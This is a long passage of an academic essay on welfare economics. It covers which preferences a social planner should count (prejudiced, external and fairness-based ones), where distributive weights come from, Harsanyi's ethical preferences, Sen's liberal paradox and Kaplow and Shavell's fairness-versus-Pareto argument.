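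Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, doubts that well-being consists in satisfying preferences. In a 2009 article, he and the economist Michael McPherson argue that preferences are only evidence of what is good for people, and are reliable evidence only when people are pursuing their own interests and judge them reasonably well. On this view, Cal's choice of Equal isn't evidence that he would be better off there. Ida's objection is good evidence that she would be worse off, unless she would soon get used to her neighbours. This test can't settle whether the council should protect her from that loss, because it only assesses whether preferences are good evidence of welfare.

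Many economists exclude preferences like Cal's without proposing a filter or having to justify the exclusion, because their models start by assuming that people's preferences are self-centred. Manski criticises this practice, which is common in welfare economics, and calls for theorists to include broader preferences.

The table applies the main filters to two versions of Ida, one who despises the minority and objects on principle, and one who wishes them no harm but would feel uneasy every day. It also includes Ann's plain wish for a higher income.

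| What the filter keeps | Ida, from contempt | Ida, from unease | Jack | Cal | Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences free of ill will | out | in | in | in | in |
| Preferences that don't deny equal worth | out | in | in | in | in |
| Preferences about one's own life only | out | out | out | out | in |
| Self-interested preferences | out | in | out | out | in |
| Impartial preferences | out | out | in | in | out |

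No single filter in the table removes both versions of Ida's preference and keeps the other three preferences. The impartiality filter comes close, but it also removes Ann's wish for income and everybody else's wish for food. A theorist can use it to select judgments about justice, but she needs another filter for people's interests, and that filter may let Ida's unease back in as an interest.

### Preferences that rest on other preferences

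Often a planner can't separate Ida's wish about her neighbours from everything else she wants, though we have assumed so far that this is possible. Suppose Ida chose to live forty minutes from her job to avoid the minority, when she could have lived ten minutes away on a mixed street. She now wants a bus to work. This preference is as personal as any, but she has it only because of her prejudice.

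A planner who removes only Ida's wish about her neighbours will still count her wish for the bus in full, and may end up paying to make segregation more convenient. To remove the prejudice and all its effects, the planner has to work out what Ida would want if she were unprejudiced. She would then live near her job and have no use for the bus, but the actual Ida still has to get to work.

Riley (2008), in *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, reports that Dworkin rejected utilitarianism as unfair because personal and external preferences are sometimes "inextricably tied together" in this way. Harsanyi conceded that they may be inseparable. He proposed refusing to count choices whose content makes them impermissible, for example because they show undue bias against other people's interests. The council could then reject Ida's demand to close the housing and still consider her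 request for a bus. This policy is workable, but the council would no longer be trying to find out what she would want without the prejudice.

A preference can also rest on somebody else's prejudice. Suppose Ida has no objection to the minority, but house buyers do, and she expects her house to lose value if the housing opens. Her preference against the housing is self-interested, well informed and free of malice, so it would pass most of the filters above. But if the council acted on it, the council would still be giving effect to the buyers' prejudice.

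The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), which Chang cites. A state court had taken custody of a white child from her mother, who had married a black man, because it expected the child to suffer from other people's prejudice. The child's interest in avoiding that suffering was entirely her own. The Supreme Court still held that the law could not give effect to private biases, even indirectly.

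But excluding every personal preference that rests on a view about other people would go too far. Dworkin considered someone who wants to consume less so that others can have more, and suggested that a utilitarian shouldn't count this preference. Chang objects that a planner would then have a reason to push that person into consuming more, or to stop environmentalists from spending their time on recycling. He quotes Michael Hanemann's remark that no economist estimating the demand for fish ever proposed leaving out the Catholics who ate it out of duty.

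Chang would instead count people's moral views when they shape what those people want for their own lives, but not when they want to impose them on others. If Cal turns down a raise because it would widen the gap, a planner should respect that. But the planner should not count his preference for Equal, which would also lower Ann's well-being by 5 units.

Chang's example shows how hard this line is to apply. He accepts that people's moral objections to encountering pornography can justify limits on its public display, if they care about the character of their own experience and not about how others live. But Ida can say that she cares about the character of her own street. She differs from someone who dislikes a shop window mostly in what she would take from other people. A family that can't move in loses a home, while a shopkeeper who has to change his display loses much less. To reject Ida's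 claim on this ground, the council must compare those burdens, and sorting preferences into personal and external ones can't do that.

### Would a rough line be enough?

A defender of filters could say that a rough line is good enough for policy, since officials often work with blurred categories. This is a reasonable answer in Ida's case, because the council can ignore every objection to the minority's presence without investigating which residents are malicious. It will sometimes ignore a harmless anxiety, but a resident who feels uneasy for a while loses less than a family that can't find a home.

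The same approach does more damage to preferences about equality. A person who objects to a gap may at once dislike being behind, think the gap unjust and worry about its effects. If a planner removes every objection that might be envy, she will mostly remove the objections of people who have less. Nearly all of these mistakes favour inequality, so they don't cancel out.

A theorist could limit the harm from mistakes by giving doubtful preferences less weight instead of none. Sen and Williams mention that self-regarding preferences could be valued more highly than other-regarding ones. Chang thinks hostile preferences must be removed entirely, because even with less weight, enough of them would still outweigh the interests of a small minority. Cal's preference doesn't threaten anyone's place in society, so partial weight is a more reasonable response to doubts about his motives.

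### Rights instead of filters

Another reply is that rights can protect people from vicious preferences, so nobody has to sort the preferences. In 1917 the US Supreme Court struck down laws that prohibited black people from living in white neighbourhoods, and in 1948 it stopped states from enforcing private agreements with the same purpose. The judges didn't need to know whether the white residents felt contempt or unease. Goodin calls such rights output filters. They rule out certain decisions, whereas input filters remove certain preferences before anyone decides. Cal and Jack fare better under rights than under most input filters, because their views still count in the choice among the remaining options.

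Even if the council can't keep the minority off Ida's street, it still has to decide where to build a park and where to draw the boundary between two schools. Hostile residents can sway many such decisions without violating anyone's rights. Goodin notes that ruling out every option that might appeal to people's vicious preferences would also prevent them from expressing decent preferences about the same options.

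Someone also has to decide which rights people have. Dworkin used the distinction between personal and external preferences to help choose them, so rights can't replace that distinction. Taggart (2016), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, argues that strict welfare economists can't treat rights as "trumps", because they judge every policy by its effects on well-being. They can recommend a right as a useful rule, but not as a limit on the pursuit of welfare.

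Appealing to rights also helps little in choosing between Equal and Unequal. Neither state restricts anyone's speech or religion, or where anyone may live. A right to an equal income would settle the matter, but Ann and Cal's disagreement is about whether people have such a right.

### Whose moral theory?

The most general objection is that any filter on preferences applies a moral theory, when aggregating preferences was supposed to supply one. Arrow had already said that deciding which preferences are relevant is a value judgment. Harsanyi admitted that he had no general account of how to decide this. He notes in a footnote that the philosopher Leonard Nelson distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests but gave no clear criterion for telling them apart. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory would be "a major step forward" and left it for another occasion.

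Defenders of filters reply that filters rely only on the moral ideas that already underlie aggregation, but utilitarians disagree about what those ideas are. Chang starts from an ideal observer equally concerned for everybody and concludes that external preferences should be excluded. The philosopher Eric Rakowski argues that excluding them abandons utilitarianism's motivating idea, which on one account is that moral principles are justified if self-interested people would choose them without knowing their own desires and abilities. Riley doubts that utilitarians can consistently exclude external preferences if they treat all satisfactions as the same in kind. His own version, based on John Stuart Mill, ranks the kind of satisfaction connected with justice above every other kind, which is a substantial moral claim.

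The objection doesn't show that theorists should count every preference, because including the torturer's pleasure is also a moral choice, and most people would think it a worse one. Theorists should judge a filter by how much it assumes beyond what they need in order to aggregate at all. The council can reject contempt for the minority by assuming only that all residents count equally, which it already assumes when it gives each of them a say.

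Cal's preference for Equal doesn't conflict with that assumption. Chang's main complaint about external preferences is that they deny other people equal concern and respect, and Cal's preference doesn't favour or belittle anyone. Chang would exclude it anyway, because satisfying it would impose a moral view on people who don't share it. But Ann, Ben and Cal have to live under some distribution, and Ann and Cal disagree about which one is just. If the theorist removes Cal's opinion and then chooses between the sum rule and maximin herself, she imposes her own view of distribution on all three.

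## Preferences about preferences and the charge of incompleteness

A theorist who ignores Cal's opinion about distribution still needs somebody's opinion about it. The charge that her framework is an incomplete ethics rests on an argument in four steps:

1. Most real choices help some people and harm others, and then the Pareto principle can't rank the options.
2. To rank them anyway, a theorist needs distributive weights, which fix how much one person's gain counts against another's loss, or a rule such as maximin that does the same job.
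3. If she leaves out what people themselves think about distribution, the weights have to come from an analyst, a planner or the status quo.
4. The framework therefore yields ethical verdicts only on condition that somebody supplies an ethics of distribution.

Supporters of the argument often add that people's own views, including what Arrow called "values about values", should fill the gap. This further claim is harder to defend than the four steps.

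### Where the weights come from

The argument would fail if the axioms of rational choice could supply the weights. In 1955 Harsanyi stated a theorem that comes close, which Kaneko and Nzitat (2007) set out in *A Critical Consideration of Harsanyi’s Preference Utilitarianism*. Each person ranks lotteries over social states, and so does society. All these rankings satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, under which a lottery is worth the average of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Whenever every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too. It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

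W = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ + β

In 1979, Zoltan Domotor corrected a flaw in Harsanyi's proof. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which may be large, small, zero or negative.

Suppose the payoffs to Ann, Ben and Cal, (9, 5, 5) in Unequal and (15, 3, 3) in Steep, are utilities of this kind, and give Ben and Cal a weight of 1 each. Steep has the higher weighted total if Ann's weight is above two thirds, and Unequal does if it is below. No axiom determines what her weight should be. Giving everybody a weight of 1 isn't neutral, because expected utility theory leaves the scale of each person's utility arbitrary. We could double all of Ann's numbers and they would represent her preferences just as well, but she would then count for twice as much.

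Manski argues in *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) that in practice economists choose the weights themselves. His examples include the theory of optimal income taxation, which James Mirrlees founded in 1971. Mirrlees's model assumes that people have the same tastes for consumption and leisure and differ only in how much they can earn. The planner applies a concave function to each person's utility and then adds up the results, much as the prioritarian rule does. The function's curvature affects how much redistribution is optimal in the model. Manski points out that researchers choose this curvature rather than estimate it from the population's views on equality.

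In 2016, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed weighting people by their observable characteristics and wrote that such weights capture "society's concerns for fairness". Manski remarks that the phrase appears to imply an outside authority, perhaps a moral philosopher, who assigns the weights. Stantcheva later surveyed people about whether income and estate taxes are fair, but did not define "fair" for them.

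In economic models of climate policy, the discount rate determines how much future losses count. At a rate of 1% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as $37 today, and at 4% it counts as $2. In 2007 Nicholas Stern used a relatively low rate and recommended rapid cuts in emissions, while William Nordhaus used a higher one and recommended slow, moderate action. People not yet born can't be asked which rate they would accept, and although people alive today could be, Manski reports that researchers choose the rate themselves.

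The status quo can also supply the weights. Some cost-benefit analyses add up what each person would pay for a change from the present situation, which gives more weight to the wishes of rich people because they can pay more. Manski discusses a review of criminal justice research by Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael, who admit that a test of this kind would move police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. They still defend the method because those who gain from a policy that passes the test could in principle compensate those who lose. Unless somebody actually pays the compensation, though, the poor neighbourhood is left with fewer police. Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael also recommend a separate study of equity, but Manski notes that they don't explain how to combine it with the cost-benefit result.

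Health economists come closer to asking the public. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost, using survey evidence about how people value different states of health on a scale from 0 (dead) to 1 (perfect health). The answers help determine what each treatment is worth, but the respondents never chose to have them averaged. One patient's improvement from 0.2 to 0.4 counts the same as another's from 0.6 to 0.8, and somebody who thinks the sicker patient should come first can't express this by valuing states of health.

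*Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) considers ranking policies by the welfare of whoever is at a chosen point in the distribution, such as the median, instead of by an average. For Ann, Ben and Cal, the median is 4 in Equal, 5 in Unequal and 3 in Steep, so Unequal ranks first. If the analyst chose the top of the distribution instead, Steep would rank first.

These examples are good evidence that economists set the weights in several important fields, but they don't show that economists set them badly. Samuelson thought it was legitimate for economists to study the consequences of value judgments "whether or not they are shared by the theorist". An economist who reports the best tax schedule for each of several curvatures is doing this. She supplies an ethical judgment of her own only if she picks one curvature and calls the result optimal.

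A theorist could also supply no weights and make only Pareto comparisons, as the new welfare economists tried to do. But if a society in Steep moves only when the Pareto principle recommends it, it will stay in Steep, because Ann would lose from either alternative. Refusing to weigh her losses against Ben's and Cal's gains has the same effect as giving her a veto.

### Desires about one's own desires

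Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to account for preferences about preferences, some of which concern only a single person. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who wants to take his drug and also wants to refrain. The addict wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on, and Frankfurt called this kind of desire a second-order volition. An economist who infers the addict's utility from what he buys will record only the desire he acts on, and designers of systems that learn people's values from behaviour face the same difficulty.

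It isn't obvious why the second-order desire should have more authority. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that it is only another desire, so it just adds one more competing desire to the conflict. If its authority depends on a third-order desire, the series may never end. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit himself decisively to one of his desires, and that no further question then arises about what he wants.

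Sen gave economists a version of the idea in "Rational Fools" (1977). He first distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone who feels sick when she hears that a government tortures prisoners has sympathy, because their suffering lowers her own welfare. Someone else may feel no worse but think the torture is wrong and be willing to give up something to stop it. She acts from commitment, and so may not choose what is best for her.

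The distinction resembles Ng's between minding and concerning, but commitment doesn't have to be concern for anyone's welfare. Commitment therefore fits Cal's objection to the gap, which counted as irrational under Ng's definitions.

Sen complained that economists expect a single ranking to show what a person would choose, what is in her interest and what she thinks ought to happen. To separate these, he proposed meta-rankings, which are rankings of rankings. There are six ways to rank Equal, Unequal and Steep without ties. Cal puts Steep last by both his tastes and his values, but he ranks Unequal above Equal by his tastes and Equal above Unequal by his values. If he thinks the ranking by his values is morally better than the one by his tastes, and that both are better than any ranking with Steep on top, he has a partial meta-ranking of the six.

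With meta-rankings, the theorist can choose between tastes and values without imposing her own answer, because she can ask each person which ranking should represent him. But people may answer differently. Suppose Cal chooses his values and Ann and Ben choose their tastes. If the three then vote between Equal and Unequal, Unequal wins by two votes to one, although Ann and Ben have voted for their own incomes and Cal has voted for what he thinks is just. The theorist can't tell from their meta-rankings whether she should combine such different things in one vote, or how to weigh one person against another.

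### Ethical preferences

Harsanyi's solution was to have each person do the weighing. His 1955 article distinguishes a person's subjective preferences, what she actually prefers for any reason, from her ethical preferences, what she prefers when she makes herself think impartially. To find her ethical preferences, she imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society and asks which state she would choose. Her expected payoff is 4 in Equal, 6.33 in Unequal and 7 in Steep, so she prefers Steep.

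Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he concluded that they would protect the worst-off position and so choose Unequal. Manski observes that Harsanyi's choosers treat everyone equally beforehand but have no guarantee against extreme inequality afterwards. He adds that Rawls's rule guarantees a minimum but ignores how well-being is distributed above it. Harsanyi and Rawls each thought that all rational people would agree with him. Arrow wrote in his 1973 review of Rawls's book, "There cannot be any rule that is completely acceptable to all."

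If everybody did reach the same ethical preferences, nobody would have to combine them. Kaneko and Nzitat report that Harsanyi at first treated these shared preferences as society's own. He later seemed to retreat to the claim that they belong to individuals, perhaps because of criticism from Prasanta Pattanaik and Peter Diamond. Pattanaik had suggested distinguishing private, ethical and social preferences in 1968.

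Kaneko and Nzitat's model contains all three. They call it a double-profile approach because it has one profile of private preferences and another of ethical ones. Each person first forms an ethical ranking from her beliefs about everyone's private preferences. She is an ordinary citizen, so her beliefs may be false, and she may ignore strangers or count an enemy's gain as a loss. Kaneko and Nzitat assume Harsanyi's axioms and that she ethically approves of at least one change that benefits only her. It follows that her ethical utility is the sum of some people's private utilities, including her own, minus the sum of some others'. An impartial outside observer who knows everyone's ethical rankings then combines them into a social ranking.

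The observer needs a scale for comparing the strength of different people's ethical preferences. If one change raises only Ann's ethical utility, another raises only Ben's, and the two gains are equal on this scale, the observer must treat the changes as equally good for society. If she also accepts weak Pareto, social utility is the sum of everyone's ethical utilities. Kaneko and Nzitat don't claim that such an objective scale exists, and Kaneko argued against it in 1984.

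The choice of scale can determine the result even when nobody's opinion about distribution changes. Suppose that Ann's ethical ranking depends only on her own welfare, that Ben's gives equal weight to his own welfare and Cal's, and that Cal's gives Ben's welfare half as much weight as his own. If everybody's own welfare has a weight of 1 in their ethical utility, the weights on each person's welfare add up to 1 for Ann, 1.5 for Ben and 2 for Cal, and Unequal beats Steep by 26.5 to 25.5. If each citizen instead divides a single unit of weight among the same people in the same proportions, Steep beats Unequal by 21 to 19.

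Cal's welfare counts once in his own ethical ranking and again in Ben's. Kaneko and Nzitat acknowledge that this is the multiple counting Ng criticised. The observer could avoid it by combining private preferences directly, but then the citizens' ethical views would have no influence.

The model also cannot represent some ethical views, including Cal's. Its axioms make a person's ethics a weighted sum of private utilities. Ann, Ben and Cal all privately prefer Unequal to Equal, so a weighted sum can rank Equal higher only if at least one weight is negative. If Cal gave Ann a negative weight, he would think it an improvement if she fell from 4 to 0 in Equal while he and Ben stayed at 4, whereas an egalitarian would think it worse. A negative weight would therefore represent ill will toward Ann rather than the view that the gap is unjust.

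Concern for fair chances is also hard to accommodate. In Diamond's 1967 example, two people in the same position both want something that can't be divided. If giving it to one is exactly as good as giving it to the other, the axioms imply that tossing a coin is no better than handing it to one of them. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gave both a fair chance. Kenjiro Nakamura and Mikio Nakayama replied that for someone who doesn't yet know which of the two she is, handing it to a particular person is already a lottery. Kaneko and Nzitat answer that this saves the axiom only by ensuring that the axiom never applies to the case, and they see no reason to judge a real coin toss from an imaginary position.

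### Choosing how to choose

A planner could ask citizens which rule she should use to combine their preferences. Manski concludes that she would then need a second-order welfare function to combine their answers. If she asked people about that function as well, she would need another rule for those answers. Personal preferences alone therefore can't determine everything in welfare economics. Kaneko and Nzitat mention that one could think of the outside observer as an ideal computer that holds everyone's preferences. Kaneko had argued that such a machine couldn't decide until somebody gave it rules for deciding.

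On Frankfurt's account, a person can end the series of higher-order desires by making up her mind. A divided society can end its own series only where its members agree. For example, Ben may favour the sum rule and Cal maximin, but if both accept that a majority vote should decide between them, they can settle the matter without asking anything further, though the theorist can't guarantee such agreement.

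Perhaps a rule could instead justify itself. The economist Semih Koray studied this possibility in 2000. He assumed that everyone knows everyone else's preferences and ranks the available rules by the outcomes they would produce. A rule is self-selective if people who use it to choose among rules choose that same rule.

Many familiar rules fail this test. Suppose nine citizens rank the three states as follows:

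| Citizens | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Steep | Unequal | Equal |
| 3 | Unequal | Equal | Steep |
| 2 | Equal | Unequal | Steep |

If the state with the most first choices wins, Steep wins with four votes. The method in Arrow's club election here gives three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, and Unequal wins with 21 points to 17 for Steep and 16 for Equal. If the citizens then choose between these two methods by counting first choices, the points method wins, because five of the nine prefer Unequal to Steep. The citizens have then rejected the method they used to decide.

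Koray considered rules that always choose a single outcome, treat all the options alike, and choose any option that everybody ranks first. He proved that when there are at least three options, such a rule selects itself for every profile and against every set of rivals only if it makes one person a dictator. The proof has much in common with Arrow's. The rivals may include rules that would choose any of the losing options, so a self-selective rule must make the same choice when some of those options are removed. The points method failed to do this in Arrow's election.

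But the theorem assumes that people care about rules only for their results. This excludes a preference that supporters of inclusion want to count: somebody may prefer majority voting because it gives everyone an equal say, even when she expects to lose. In 2008 Koray and Arkadii Slinko also found self-selective rules without a dictator, for societies whose constitution has already excluded inefficient rival rules, but the citizens then need a way to agree on the constitution. The theorem therefore makes it unlikely that a rule could justify itself without the citizens' agreement, but it doesn't prove that they can't choose a rule together.

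### Dividing a pie

Much depends on the rule for combining opinions about fairness. For example, in *By Which It May Be Judged*, a 2012 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines three people who find a pie in unclaimed territory at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it. Yancy thinks a third each is fair, and Xannon thinks fairness means giving equal weight to everyone's ideas of fairness.

Suppose Xannon would also propose thirds if asked for a specific division. Averaging the three proposals gives Zaire (1 + 1/3 + 1/3)/3, or 5/9 of the pie, and leaves the others with 2/9 each. If Zaire sincerely thought half was fair and said so, he would get only 7/18, so exaggerating gets him more than he thinks he deserves.

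Xannon could use the median proposal for each person's share instead of the average. Everyone would then get a third, however much Zaire claimed. But if all three claimed the whole pie, each person's median share would be zero, while averaging would give each of them a third. To choose between the median and the average, Xannon needs some view about what makes a division fair.

Now suppose that Xannon has no proposal except to follow the average. If x is the share that Xannon's proposal gives Zaire, then x = (1 + 1/3 + x)/3, so x is 2/3. Zaire gets even more because Xannon defers. If all three people were like Xannon, the equation would be x = (x + x + x)/3, which is true of any share. Yudkowsky likewise says it is circular to define fairness as whatever everyone thinks is fair, just as it would be to define the counting numbers as whatever anyone thinks is a number. People can defer to one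 another about fairness only if some of them have an opinion of their own.

### Claims about justice and wants

Yudkowsky has no doubt that a third each is fair, whatever Zaire thinks. His position suggests a serious objection to counting opinions about justice at all. When Cal says that Unequal is unjust, we should ask whether his claim is true. He doesn't want a planner to add his conviction to the total alongside someone else's liking for wine. If he is right, it shouldn't matter how many people disagree, and if he is wrong, it is hard to see why his mistake should count.

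This objection is convincing for many disagreements about fairness. Yudkowsky says people may disagree because they reason badly from a shared standard, are wrong about the facts, or mean different things by "fair". Suppose there is only enough pie to keep one of three starving people alive. Someone who values equity and concludes that they should split it equally has probably reasoned badly, because all three would die, while drawing lots would give each an equal chance of survival. A planner should explain the mistake, or correct any factual error, rather than average the mistaken conclusion with the correct one.

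If people mean different things by "fair", there may be no mistake to correct. In *The pie example appears to treat "fair" as a 1-place word*, an online discussion of the case, one reader argues that fairness is as subjective as beauty. On this reader's account, Yancy divides windfalls equally by weight, Zaire divides them equally by desire, and neither has the one true concept.

But even if there is a truth about justice, the planner can't look it up. If she sets r at one half in the prioritarian rule, her choice is as fallible as Cal's opinion. The objection therefore gives her no reason to prefer her own weights to his, unless she has better arguments for them.

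It also leaves two reasons to consult the citizens. The first is that their opinions may be evidence of what is just. If each person independently has a 60% chance of being right about a question with two possible answers, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But opinions about justice are far from independent. Most people in India and China let a lottery winner keep the money, while most Canadians did not, so if only one answer is right, a very large majority in at least one of these countries is wrong.

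The other reason is that citizens have to live under the distribution the planner chooses. Most of us think people are entitled to a say in such decisions even when they may be mistaken, which is why we don't test voters on their political philosophy. This is a reason to give Cal a vote, but not to treat his conviction as part of his welfare.

### Must a theory of welfare be a whole ethics?

A defender of welfare economics could accept all four steps of the argument and deny that they are a criticism. A theory of welfare is supposed to describe how well people's lives go. If (9, 5, 5) correctly measures how well Ann, Ben and Cal are doing in Unequal, the theory has succeeded, and anyone can combine its results with whatever theory of justice she likes. This is a good answer for an economist who stops there, or who advises officials on the basis of the officials' own values, as Bergson recommended,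 but not for one who goes on to say which tax schedule is optimal.

Utilitarians have a different answer, because they do specify the weights. They count a unit of welfare the same whoever receives it, and Harsanyi argued for this. Rawls argued for protecting the worst off. A theory whose defenders state its weights and argue for them isn't incomplete, even if we find the argument unconvincing or object to imposing its conclusion on citizens who reject it. The remaining dispute is about who has the authority to decide the weights.

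The same is true of a theory that counts citizens' views. Somebody has to choose how to combine those views. In the pie case, replacing the median with the average moves two ninths of the pie from Yancy and Xannon to Zaire. Adding another layer of preferences doesn't remove such choices, so the claim that including people's views would complete the ethics is mistaken.

The charge of incompleteness does hold against a theorist who claims to rely only on people's preferences, leaves out their views about distribution, and still says which of Equal, Unequal and Steep is best. She has taken her weights from somewhere else, and she should explain to Ann, Ben and Cal where she got them and why they should accept them. If she counts their views, she should instead defend her method for combining them. That may be easier, because Ann and Cal can both accept a majority vote even if they disagree about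 what the result should be.

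## What follows when preferences about fairness are counted

A theorist who counts people's values has to apply the Pareto principle to those values too, including values about matters most of us would leave to the individual. Sen showed in 1970 that this can conflict with personal liberty.

### Two readers and one book

Chang retells Sen's example, which has two people, a prude and a lewd man, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would rather not read the book, but the thought of the other man enjoying it bothers him even more. The lewd man would like to read it, but he would like even more to see the prude shocked by it. They rank the possible states as follows:

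| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book himself. The lewd man would rather read it than have nobody read it, so society should rank his reading it above nobody reading it. The prude would rather have nobody read it than read it himself, so society should rank nobody reading it above the prude reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so the Pareto principle ranks the first above the second. These rankings form a cycle, so whichever state society chooses, another ranks above it.

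The conflict depends on what each man wants the other to read. If each cared only about his own reading, both would be content for the lewd man to have the book, and liberty and the Pareto principle would agree. A mild interest in the other man's reading wouldn't cause the conflict either. If the prude minded reading the book more than he minded the lewd man reading it, the two would no longer agree that the prude should read it rather than the lewd man.

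Preferences about fairness can have the same effect. Suppose Ben and Cal are each offered a bonus. Each values his own at 2, all things considered, but thinks such bonuses are unfair to the rest of the staff and would give up 3 to stop the other from getting one. If each decides about his own bonus, both accept, because refusing would not stop the other. Each then gains 2 and loses 3, so both would have preferred that neither accept.

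Sen concluded that society should sometimes disregard the Pareto principle. The philosopher Robert Nozick went further and always gave rights priority, so that a social ranking applies only to the options that remain after people have exercised their rights. In 1974, the philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested that people should be able to waive their rights. The prude could then agree to read the book if the lewd man agrees not to, and Ben and Cal could agree to refuse their bonuses. Supporters of this solution point out that the freedom to make contracts is itself an important liberal right.

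Sen objected that Gibbard's solution always sacrifices personal rights to people's wish to meddle. He also doubted that the lewd man could make sure the prude really read the book. Chang replies that each man cares more about what the other reads than about his own comfort, so respecting their priorities means letting them make the trade. Chang regards enforcement as a practical problem that doesn't affect whether the trade would be good.

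Chang's reply is convincing when the two men actually agree, but less so when a planner gives the prude the book merely because she knows how both men rank the states. Coleman (2003), in *The Grounds of Welfare*, observes that we can't infer consent from preference, since people sometimes refuse what they would prefer, often because they think it wrong. A social welfare function takes only rankings as input, so it has no information about whether anyone has waived a right. To protect liberty, a theorist must either include people's consent in the description of the social states or leave some decisions to individuals before she ranks anything.

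### Fairness as a taste

A theorist can count people's preferences about fairness without adopting fairness as a principle herself. The legal scholars Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, hold that the law should depend only on how it affects individuals' well-being. They accept that people can have a taste for fairness, which they elsewhere compare to a taste for fine wine. If a disproportionate punishment upsets people, their distress counts against it. Kaplow and Shavell also value ideas of fairness as rough guides to good policy and as rules that discourage everyday selfishness, but they reject giving fairness any weight beyond its effects on well-being.

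This view counts Ben's humiliation at the gap between his income and Ann's, as it should. It counts Cal's conviction only if "well-being" means getting what one wants, and even then it doesn't consider whether he has good reasons for that conviction.

Hockett (2008) argues in *Pareto versus Welfare* that treating fairness as a taste misunderstands what a standard is. A speed limit applies to a driver even if he would prefer to go through a neighbourhood at 120 miles an hour. Similarly, Cal thinks Ann should accept an equal division whether or not she likes equality. A planner who records only the strength of Cal's feeling leaves out what Cal thinks Ann owes to other people.

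Hockett's objection correctly describes what Cal believes, but it doesn't show what the planner should do about it. Ann may believe just as firmly that people should keep what they earn, and the planner can't enforce both standards. The planner can weigh the two beliefs as preferences, put them to a vote as opinions, or decide who is right. Kaplow and Shavell's proof concerns a planner who decides who is right and herself gives weight to a principle of fairness.

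### The proof

Kaplow and Shavell first consider symmetric cases, in which everyone is in the same position. Suppose all drivers are equally likely to cause an accident and to be injured in one, and face the same harms and the same burden of driving carefully. Any rule about compensation then affects them all equally. If we choose a rule because it is fair, and it differs from the one that is best for well-being, every driver is worse off. Kaplow and Shavell think such cases are especially important because the Golden Rule and the categorical imperative also require us to ignore differences in people's positions. But concerns about distribution don't arise in symmetric cases, since nobody has more than anyone else.

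Their second argument covers cases where people's positions differ:

1. If fairness has any weight of its own, there must be two possible regimes, Fair and Unfair, such that everyone is equally well off in both and Fair ranks higher. For example, wrongdoers might compensate their victims in Fair. In Unfair they pay higher fines instead, and social insurance pays the victims.
2. Let Unfair-II be the same as Unfair, except that lower administrative costs make everyone slightly better off. Everyone is then better off in Unfair-II than in Fair.
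3. If the savings are small enough, they don't outweigh the difference in fairness, so Fair still ranks above Unfair-II.
4. Society therefore ranks Fair above a regime that everyone would be better off in, which violates the weak Pareto principle.

Suppose three people each have a well-being of 10 in both Fair and Unfair, and a planner adds 1 to the total if the outcome is fair. Fair scores 31 and Unfair scores 30. A third outcome, Unfair-II, is also unfair but gives each person 10.01. It scores 30.03, so the planner chooses Fair although all three people would be better off in Unfair-II.

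The third step assumes continuity, which here means that a small enough change in what people have can't outweigh a definite advantage in fairness. Kaplow and Shavell stress that they need only a weak version of this assumption. Even if the planner treats administrative savings as a trillion times more important than fairness, they can choose savings small enough for the proof to work. They need continuity in only one thing that everybody wants, such as money or peanuts.

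The proof has limited bearing on the choice between Equal and Unequal. Kaplow and Shavell's definition of "fairness" excludes principles that concern only the distribution of well-being, so a planner may use maximin. They even say that their formal framework would allow her to favour Joe because he is tall. The proof therefore gives her no reason to prefer the sum rule to maximin. It is also no objection to choosing Equal on the ground that Ben and Cal prefer it, unless the utilities measure only what people receive.

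### Fairness that gives way to unanimity

The simplest counterexample in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (Chang 2000) uses fairness only to break ties. A planner might rank states by total well-being and consider fairness only when two totals are equal. In the example above, she would rank Fair above Unfair, since both totals are 30, but Unfair-II above both. She never violates the Pareto principle, although her ranking depends on more than well-being. She violates continuity, because giving each person an extra penny under Unfair, however small its effect, reverses her ranking of the two regimes.

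Kaplow and Shavell had already said that they wouldn't take a tiebreaking principle seriously, since under it the smallest saving outweighs any amount of unfairness. Their objection to the tiebreaker is reasonable, but Chang's main proposal gives fairness much more influence. It entitles everyone to the state that a theory of fairness ranks best, and society may replace that state only with one that everyone prefers. Since most laws leave someone worse off, fairness would prevail over well-being in most cases.

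Under this rule, a tiny change in what one person gains or loses can still reverse the decision. The planner gives up the fairest state if a million people would each gain a penny from doing so, but keeps it if one of them would lose a penny, however much the others would gain. Chang thinks this is what it means to take waivable rights seriously. His position is easier to accept when the person refusing has suffered a serious wrong than when that person would lose a penny.

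Kaplow and Shavell exploit this weakness with an example about Bill, the richest person in his society:

- In A, Bill is very rich, everyone else is close to starving, and nobody's rights are violated.
- In B, the government takes a cent from Bill in violation of his rights, and everyone else is much better off than in A.
- In C, nobody's rights are violated. Bill is much poorer than in A, and the others are better off than in A but less well off than in B.

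Kaplow and Shavell read Chang's approach as ranking A above B because of Bill's right, B above C because everyone is better off in B, and C above A because C produces more welfare. Society then chooses A if only A and B are available, but B if C is available too. They consider it absurd that the choice between A and B could depend on C, which society would never choose.

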